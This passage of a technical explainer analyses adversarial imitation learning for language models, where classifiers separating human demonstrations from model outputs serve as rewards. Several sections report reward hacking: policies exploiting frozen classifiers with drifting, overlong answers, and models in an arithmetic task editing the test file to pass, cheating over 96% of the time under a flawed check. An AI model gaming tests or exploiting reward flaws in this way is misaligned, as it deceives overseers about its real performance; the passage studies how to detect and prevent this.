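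The frozen classifier also did far less damage when training began from the original model. Answer lengths stayed close to those of the demonstrations, and the policy trained with the refitted classifier won 53.4% of direct comparisons, which is too close to even to be conclusive. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the original model's answers differed more from the demonstrations, so the classifier had more to learn from. Its initial AUC was 0.83 against the original model's answers, but only 0.52 after fine-tuning. A classifier that can hardly separate two sources gets its weights from small or accidental differences, and a long run of reinforcement learning then amplifies those differences.

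### Classifiers that read whole answers

A developer cannot simply remove length as an input when the classifier is a language model that reads the full text. Chi and colleagues' method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), uses such a classifier. The classifier starts as a copy of the student model with an added layer that outputs a score at the last token. For each prompt, the student generates eight answers, and the pairwise loss trains the classifier to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above each of them. GRPO then trains the student using the scores as rewards.

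To test a fixed classifier, the researchers fine-tuned the student for one epoch (one pass through the data), trained the classifier on the student's answers for two epochs, and then froze it. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. When the researchers instead kept training the classifier alongside the student, training remained stable to the end, and they report no sign of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

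That claim is a little too strong, because co-training prevented a collapse but did not keep answer length at the teacher's level. On prompts like those in training, the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens. The 14-billion-parameter student's averaged 322 before training and 439 afterwards, while plain fine-tuning left the average at 319. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answer length was acceptable, which would hide some drift.

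Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GLARE*, had similar trouble with frozen classifiers on human text. Their policy reads the first part of a real meeting's transcript and a question the meeting will take up, then writes the rest of the discussion. The classifier scores a set of candidates, one of them the real continuation y⁺ and the others fresh samples from the policy. Its loss is

−ln [exp s(x, y⁺) / Σ exp s(x, y_i)]

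where the sum runs over the whole set. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the human one is its density ratio divided by the sum of all the candidates' ratios. The loss is therefore lowest when s(x, y) = ln r(x, y) + c(x), the same result as for pairs. If the set contains answers A, B and D to the sky question, their ratios add up to 7 and B is the human answer with probability 6/7.

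After each classifier update, the policy trains on the classifier's scores with a KL penalty, and its new samples become the classifier's next negatives. When Huang and colleagues froze the classifier instead, training collapsed as the policy learned to exploit it. They tracked a margin, the score of the real continuation minus the highest score among the policy's samples. The margin became strongly negative with the frozen classifier and stayed nearer zero with the refitted one. A slightly negative margin is normal, because even if the policy matched people perfectly, a human text compared with seven samples would score highest only one time in eight.

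A refitted reward can also start to penalise a behaviour that it did not penalise at first. In Damani and colleagues' arithmetic task, where a model can pass by editing the test file, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the classifier learned to treat it as a sign that a sample came from the model.

The final cheating rate was about 1%, even though an ideal classifier would favour cheating once the rate among its negatives fell below the demonstrations' 10%. Stored answers from the earlier spike probably kept the penalty in place. A policy that rarely cheats also has few chances to learn that cheating is rewarded.

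These experiments do not show that every frozen classifier must fail. Chi et al. and Wiliński et al. used very small KL weights, but training against an exact frozen logit has p_H as its optimum only when β = 1. Even at β = 1, if a trained classifier's logit is off by e(x, y), the optimum is proportional to p_H × exp(e), which puts too much probability on the texts the classifier most overrates.

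### Using a fixed snapshot without reinforcement learning

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single snapshot of the student's mistakes is enough. The method saves one answer per prompt from the untrained student, briefly fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers, and then applies DPO with the teacher's answers as preferred and the saved ones as rejected. It matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, while training ten times faster and using 27% less peak memory.

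This is consistent with the failures of frozen classifiers, because DPO raises and lowers the probabilities of stored texts. The student generates no text during training, so training can't find and reinforce new texts that a fixed score overrates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the snapshot becomes less informative as the student diverges from it.

In this method, the KL penalty pulls towards the fine-tuned student π_w, but the rejected answers come from the original student π₀. The optimum is therefore proportional to π_w × r₀^(1/β), which overshoots the human distribution even at β = 1. If fine-tuning had already moved the sky policy halfway to the human distribution, the optimum at β = 1 would give B 57% of the time and the thorough answer 2%. A developer who uses this method should stop training well before convergence.

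### Keeping the classifier and the policy in balance

Co-training can fail if the classifier is too weak, because its rewards then carry little information. It can also fail if the classifier is very accurate, because it may score every policy answer as almost certainly model-written, and a reward such as D then barely differs between answers.

**Warm-up.** Damani and colleagues train only the classifier for the first 20 steps. Chi and colleagues warm up both the student and the classifier for an epoch. On prompts like those in training, their 7-billion-parameter student's judge score was 50.8 with the full warm-up, 49.7 without the student's warm-up and 49.0 without the classifier's. Without the classifier's warm-up, co-training did no better than fine-tuning alone, which scored 49.2.

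Damani and colleagues update the classifier only while its accuracy on the latest batch is below 0.8. Above that level, the classifier stays frozen until changes in the policy bring its accuracy back down. By the earlier formula for the best possible accuracy, the threshold matters when the total variation between the two sources exceeds 0.6. In that range, the classifier is kept short of the optimum by design, and its logits will usually understate the ratio.

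The classifier can be smaller than the policy or more constrained. Huang and colleagues do both, pairing a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter classifier and training only the classifier's scoring layer and a small set of added weights. When they tried a 7-billion-parameter classifier, its loss fell much faster. Chi and colleagues found that a student and classifier of equal size worked best. For a 3-billion-parameter student, replacing the 3-billion-parameter classifier with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

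Ma and colleagues raised average judge scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD by using older, stored answers for half of the negatives. Damani and colleagues needed a small KL penalty for stories because their Llama model did not train stably without one.

Damani and colleagues say that these measures reduced the instability of their runs but did not eliminate it.

### Signs to watch during a run

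- **Policy answers score above held-out demonstrations.** With a frozen classifier, the developer should stop or refit. With a refitted one, brief dips in accuracy below 0.5 can mean only that the classifier is lagging. Ma and colleagues counted six such dips in 748 updates of a GAD run, and one when they used stored negatives.
- **A simple property drifts away from the demonstrations.** Length is the easiest to track, and it drifted in both the PARED and GAD experiments. Error rates, formatting and repeated phrases deserve the same check.
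- **Accuracy stays very high and rewards barely differ.** Accuracy figures depend on the task. The GAD run averaged 0.89 on pairs, which corresponds to about 0.81 on single texts if the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. That is close to Damani and colleagues' threshold.
- **Accuracy is near chance but the policy has not improved.** In the refitted PARED run that began from the fine-tuned model, AUC stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 while a measure of the distance between the two sets of features tripled. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), which trained an agent to play a simulated table game, reports a stable accuracy of 55% to 60% alongside poor play. The classifier had learned that experts stay close to the ball, but its logits varied too little to make a strong reward.
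- **Accuracy looks healthy but an independent test does not move.** The robot classifier in *TAD* reached an accuracy of about 0.78, while the student's success rate stayed near its starting level, at 26.2%.
- **Length, accuracy or reward swings back and forth.** Smaller policy updates, more frequent refits or older negatives may help.
- **Performance peaks and then falls.** *TAD* also trained a student on random rewards, and its success rate during training still peaked at 42%. A run with random rewards costs as much as a real one, but it tells the developer how high a peak can occur by chance.

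The average reward is a poor measure of the policy's progress. With a frozen classifier, it can rise because the policy is exploiting an error in the classifier, and with a refitted classifier, the reward's scale changes at every update.

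## Whether the ratio measures quality

Training a policy against the ratio makes its answers more like the demonstrators' answers. None of the formulas so far include the quality of each answer, so we can't tell from them whether the answers also get better.

### One ratio for every definition of quality

Suppose a developer rates the quality q(x, y) of each answer on whatever scale they care about. The density ratio is p_H divided by π, and neither depends on q. If the developer swaps the ratings of the wrong answer and the thorough one, the same data still gives the same ratio and the same best classifier. A reward model trained on preference labels would change, because the annotators would prefer different answers.

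Suppose a developer rates the four answers to the sky question 0.7, 0.6, 0 and 1.0. The answers' ratios are 0.83, 6, 3 and 0.17, so the answer the developer rates highest has the lowest ratio, and the one rated 0 has the second highest. A teacher collecting examples of a common misconception might rate the same answers 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the same classifier would suit the teacher better than the developer.

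More data or a larger network would not help, since these are the scores of a perfect classifier.

### The covariance identity

The ratio can still correlate with quality. Average the product of the two over the policy's answers:

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) q(x, y) = Σ p_H(y|x) q(x, y)

because π times r is p_H. The average of r alone is 1, provided the policy gives some probability to every answer that people write. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

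Cov_policy(r, q) = E_human[q] − E_policy[q]

The ratio correlates positively with quality over the model's samples exactly when the demonstrators' answers are better on average than the model's. By the developer's ratings, the demonstrators' answers average 0.58 and the model's average 0.75, so the covariance is −0.17, or a correlation of −0.59.

| What the developer values | Ratings of A, B, C, D | Human mean | Policy mean | Covariance with r | Covariance with the logit |
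|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.7, 0.6, 0, 1 | 0.58 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Correctness | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Only the short, correct answer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.19 |
| Examples of a misconception | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.10 | +0.08 |

The third row shows that the identity holds for r but not for its logarithm. Answer A's ratio of 0.83 is below the average of 1, but its logit of −0.18 is above the average of −0.50, because the thorough answer's very low logit pulls that average down.

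The covariance matters because it is the rate at which training changes quality. With a fixed reward R and a strong KL penalty towards the current policy, the best new policy is proportional to π exp(R/β), and its average quality is approximately

E_policy[q] + Cov_policy(R, q)/β

With r as the reward, a small step therefore raises average quality only if the demonstrators are better than the policy. With the logit, the first steps can have the opposite effect. In the earlier table for the refitted classifier, A's probability rises from 0.60 in the original policy to 0.63 at β = 2, then falls towards the human 0.50 as β shrinks. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, r is 1 for every answer, and the covariance is zero however quality is defined. Training on an exact, refitted ratio therefore doesn't push the policy beyond the demonstrators, even if better answers exist.

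Picking the candidate with the highest ratio can lower quality more than a small training step does. Suppose a developer draws 16 answers to the sky question from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest ratio. That answer is B 56% of the time, the wrong answer C 25% of the time, and A otherwise. Its average quality is 0.47, compared with 0.75 for an answer drawn at random.

### When the demonstrators are better

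The identity also gives the best argument for the method, since developers seldom choose demonstrators at random. They hire experts, keep highly rated answers or sample from a stronger model. Suppose professional science writers answered the sky question, giving the four answers with probabilities 0.25, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.70. Their answers have an average quality of 0.90, and the covariance is +0.15. The thorough answer now has the highest ratio, 2.33, and the wrong one has the lowest, 0.20.

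The ratio can rank a worse answer above a better one even when the covariance is positive. Answer B, which has the typo, has a ratio of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for A. The identity also applies to each prompt separately. If the demonstrators are better overall but worse on a particular prompt, the ratio for that prompt tends to be higher for worse answers.

The best evidence for this argument comes from Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), a method by Cai and colleagues that trains one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons before answering a question. As the critic, it compares an expert's answer with the policy's, reasons about both, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward of 1 for picking correctly, and the policy earns 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer. A tie earns each role an amount that the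 developer sets.

A critic trained on these rewards learns less than the full ratio. If the two answers have ratios r₁ and r₂, the first is the expert's with probability r₁/(r₁ + r₂). When the reward for a tie is 0.55, one of the settings Cai and colleagues tested, the best critic declares a tie unless one ratio is at least 1.22 times the other. Above that threshold, it names the answer with the higher ratio, regardless of the size of the gap.

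The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must use arithmetic to combine four whole numbers into 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. The third task was poetry, where GPT-5 judged the model's poems against expert ones.

| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an automatic check |
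|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion, wins against experts | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

The critic's training data did not label answers as correct or incorrect, yet training the policy against the critic raised accuracy well above that of fine-tuning. The critic also improved accuracy when it picked among the policy's own answers. A knockout tournament of 16 answers per problem raised DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

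These gains depended on the critic reasoning before it decided. Without that reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.9%, about the same as with fine-tuning. A critic that works through the problem can find an error in one of the two answers, while one that decides immediately probably relies more on style. When the critic judged answers one at a time instead of in pairs, accuracy was 36.9%.

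An answer could still resemble the demonstrations without being correct. When the critic was not also trained on a store of past answers, the policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies that fooled the critic, and accuracy fell to 35.4%. During training on poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may prefer vastly different answers at different stages of training, which would be odd for a measure of quality.

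### Better demonstrators, but no gain in accuracy

The argument from better demonstrators depends on the classifier being able to detect what makes them better. Damani and colleagues tested this on bug fixing, with 22,000 training and 500 test examples from programming-competition submissions. Each example has a problem statement, a faulty program, unit tests and a human fix. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three different rewards: the unit-test result, the classifier's output, and the product of the two.

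If all the human fixes pass their tests and half of the model's do, the identity gives a covariance of 0.5 between the ratio and correctness. Failing fixes have a ratio of zero because people never write them, and passing fixes have an average ratio of 2, so a perfect classifier would make the unit tests unnecessary.

Although the real classifier had failing fixes among its negatives, training on its output alone did not improve accuracy. The model learned to make small edits, as people do. Damani and colleagues conclude that people's editing style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness, because the size of an edit is easy to see but a correct program may look much like an incorrect one.

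The identity also explains how this can happen when the demonstrators are better. A classifier that detects only some description z of an answer estimates the ratio of descriptions, r_z, and its covariance with quality is

Cov_policy(r_z, q) = Σ p_H(z|x) q̄(x, z) − E_policy[q]

where q̄(x, z) is the average quality of the policy's own answers with description z. The demonstrators' quality has dropped out, and only the frequency of their descriptions remains. Suppose half of the model's fixes are small edits, of which 40% pass, and half are rewrites, of which 60% pass. People make only small edits, and theirs always pass. For a classifier that detects only the size of an edit, the covariance with correctness is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, so training on its score would make the model less accurate.

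Training on the product of the two rewards did much better, raising accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the unit tests alone. The distribution of edit sizes also closely matched that of the human fixes, whereas the model trained on tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, although it was prompted not to.

### Stories and cheating

Damani and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other tasks. For story writing, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 prompts paired with well-received human stories from Reddit. They replaced the unit tests with a judge model's preference for the Llama model's story over the human one. A stronger judge, GPT-5.5, compared the resulting stories with human ones on 200 test prompts.

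The combined reward raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%. Using the judge's preference alone as the reward did slightly better, but it narrowed the model's writing. More than half of that model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the other stories.

The classifier alone raised the share of wins only slightly, even though the judge strongly favored the human stories over the model's. If quality is a story's chance of beating a human story, human stories average 0.50 by definition and the starting model's stories average about 0.02. An ideal ratio over whole stories would have a covariance with quality equal to the difference, 0.48. The classifier's inputs were short descriptions of the stories, which may have left out much of what the judge preferred.

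Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task with the editable test file, measures cheating directly. The model received three or four numbers and a target, and had to return a solution file and the unchanged test file. During training, the reward came from running the solution against whatever test file the model returned. An answer counted as cheating if it passed the returned test file but failed the original. There were 15,000 training problems and 800 test problems.

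The combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with training on the original tests, with a cheating rate of about 1%. Models fine-tuned on the demonstrations and then trained on the flawed check alone cheated more than 96% of the time, both without a KL penalty and with weights of 0.001 and 0.01. Damani and colleagues explain that the KL penalty works token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one. Their classifier reads both files in full, where an altered test is easy to detect.

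Demonstrators were again better than the policy on the property that mattered, honesty. Because 10% of the demonstrations cheat, their average honesty is 0.90, while a policy that cheats 96% of the time averages 0.04. The covariance between the ratio and honesty is the difference, 0.86. The classifier alone also kept cheating low but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues do not claim that the method always prevents cheating, and they attribute its success here to demonstrations that mostly show the desired behaviour.

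### Separating sources and choosing answers

The PARED experiments measure how well a classifier separates two sources and how well it chooses among answers from one of them. Wiliński and colleagues' audience classifiers separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. Each classifier then picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers to each of 400 new prompts, and a judge model compared the pick with another of the 16 chosen at random.

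| Audience | Pick won | Pick lost | Tied | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 185 | 157 | 58 | 54.1% |
| Children | 198 | 118 | 84 | 62.7% |

The classifier for adults may have been no better than chance, since its 95% interval runs from 48.8% to 59.3%. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the similarity of the candidates is one reason. Another likely reason is that much of the AUC came from differences between the two models, as their control with GPT-5.1 on both sides indicated, and a habit that all 16 candidates share does not help to choose among them.

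Reinforcement learning gave better results. The researchers used two small models to compare several ways of training on the same 4,000 demonstrations. The figures below are the shares of decided comparisons that each trained model won against its original version.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
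| Fine-tuning, then the evaluator's scores as reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% | 51.7% |

For Qwen, PARED raised the win rate over fine-tuning from 71.9% to 80.1% for adults and from 85.8% to 91.5% for children. Its advantage over DPO is less certain because the two 95% intervals overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, the win rate was 57.9% for fine-tuning alone and 65.5% for PARED after fine-tuning. On another set of prompts, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the demonstrator, fine-tuning alone reached 56.1% and PARED after fine-tuning reached 66.6%, while PARED without fine-tuning did best at 71.7%.

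These gains are evidence that a classifier's score can improve a model that has already learned from the same demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that the ratio measures quality, because two of the classifier's eight features are another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The third row of the table shows the results of using the average of these two ratings as the reward, without the classifier. For Qwen, the average did worse than PARED and even worse than fine-tuning alone, so the way the classifier combined its features seems to have helped. For the smaller Gemma model, the average did much better than PARED.

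The gain after fine-tuning did not come from a closer overall match to the demonstrations either. In the Qwen run that reached 85.8%, the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations tripled. In the run without fine-tuning, that distance fell by 69%, but the policy won fewer comparisons than the fine-tuned model. Wiliński and colleagues note that some of the measured gains may reflect a style or length that the judge prefers.

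### Adding correctness to the labels

A developer can also change the labels so that they depend on more than who wrote the text. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this with Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL). The positives are the expert solutions and any policy solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert. The negatives are policy solutions that reach a different answer, and expert solutions to which the researchers added errors.

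These labels change the best possible logit. Let a(x, y) be the probability that answer y agrees with a randomly chosen demonstrator's conclusion. With one policy sample per demonstration, and leaving out the altered expert solutions, the same minimisation as before gives

ln [(r + a) / (1 − a)] + constant

The score now rises with agreement as well as with the ratio. For the sky question, a is 0.85 for the three correct answers and 0.15 for the wrong one. With balanced classes, the logits of A, B, C and D are 0.13, 1.54, −0.97 and −0.37. The wrong answer, C, falls from second place to last, although the thorough answer, D, still scores below A and B. The labels improve the ranking because most demonstrators are right about why the sky is blue. If most of them were wrong, agreement would lower the scores of correct answers.

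One test of the labels used grade-school mathematics problems and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the labels recorded only whether a solution came from an expert or the policy, the trained model solved 31% of the problems, and the correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18. When the labels included agreement, the model solved 56% and the correlation was 0.47. Adding the altered expert solutions raised the correlation to 0.54 but left accuracy about the same. It also reduced the reward's correlation with correct formatting from 0.28 to 0.11. In this test, separating experts from the policy captured little of what makes a solution correct.

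The main experiments used three larger models on three sets of questions: the school mathematics problems, medical questions and MMLU-Pro, which has difficult questions from many subjects. With a single score per solution, models trained with R-AIRL solved more problems than fine-tuned models in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. The largest gain for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was in mathematics, from 70.1% to 85.8%, close to the 89.0% it reached when the reward came from checking its final answers.

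Scoring every token gave the same model only 38.4% in mathematics, far worse than fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, some of its training runs had a rising reward, or a classifier accuracy falling towards chance, without a lasting gain on unseen questions. Judged by the classifier alone, such a run looks successful, because the policy's solutions score higher and become harder to tell from the positives. The researchers saw such runs more often with denser token scoring, and attribute them to classifier errors on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward.

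R-AIRL's reward was also more useful for choosing among candidates than PARED's classifiers were. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 percentage points, came from the model that solved only 38.4% of the mathematics problems. In another test, the researchers planted a single error in correct mathematics solutions and looked for the steepest fall in the reward. With a score every 15 tokens, the steepest fall was in the right place in 66% to 86% of cases, compared with 52% to 56% by chance. The planted errors were changed numbers and swapped operators, much like those in the altered expert solutions used for training, so the test provides less evidence about other kinds of mistakes.

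### Whether likelier text is better

AIRL's form of the classifier recovers ln p_H, the log of the human likelihood, instead of the ratio. Human likelihood does not measure quality in the sky example, where people give the wrong answer more often than the thorough one. The covariance between ln p_H and the developer's ratings over the policy's answers is −0.12.

When texts are long, a reward of ln p_H can also give a higher score to a text that almost no one would write than to nearly everything people do write. Suppose that at each of 200 tokens people choose the most common word 80% of the time and a rarer one 20% of the time. The most likely text uses the common word every time and has a log-probability of about −45. An ordinary human text contains about 40 of the rarer words and has a log-probability of about −100.

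Early work on language models found this problem. Holtzman and colleagues reported in 2019 that GPT-2 produced bland, repetitive text when they searched for the most likely continuation. In 2020, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues found that human ratings rose with a text's likelihood up to a point and then fell, a pattern they called the likelihood trap. Both studies used models much weaker than current ones, so they are weak evidence of how severe the problem is today.

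In a newer test from the R-AIRL experiments, the researchers drew 16 solutions per problem from models fine-tuned on the demonstrations and compared several ways of choosing one. The models' log-probabilities are estimates of ln p_H. The gains below are in percentage points over a random pick. The ranges cover three models and, for the learned reward, three densities of scoring.

| Rule for choosing | School mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
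|---|---|---|
| Highest log-probability | 0.8 to 2.8 | 2.1 to 2.7 |
| Highest learned reward | 3.7 to 11.3 | −0.2 to 8.7 |
| Most common final answer | 4.6 to 15.6 | 7.5 to 7.7 |

Likelihood predicted correctness only weakly, and it was less reliable with fewer candidates. For one model, choosing the likeliest of three mathematics solutions lowered accuracy by 1.0 point.

Cai and colleagues tested likelihood differently, by rewarding the policy's reasoning according to how likely it made the expert's answer. They tried two versions and reported the better one. On DeepMath, it came second to RARO among the methods that use no automatic check, scoring 49.3% with the 7-billion-parameter model. On Countdown, it reached only 2.2%, barely above the untrained model. They suspect that the starting model's probabilities carried too little information on this task. On poetry, the largest model won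 3.9% of comparisons with expert poems, a smaller share than after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's log-probability had also done badly as a reward in Li and colleagues' experiments.

The last row of the table also measures likelihood, but of the conclusion instead of the whole text. Choosing the most common final answer amounts to adding up the probabilities of all the solutions that reach each answer and picking the answer with the largest total. For the sky question, the correct explanation has a total human probability of 0.85 and the wrong one 0.15, even though the thorough version of the correct explanation is the rarest answer. This rule applies only where different texts can share a conclusion, so it can't be used for poems and stories. It also fails when most demonstrators make the same mistake.
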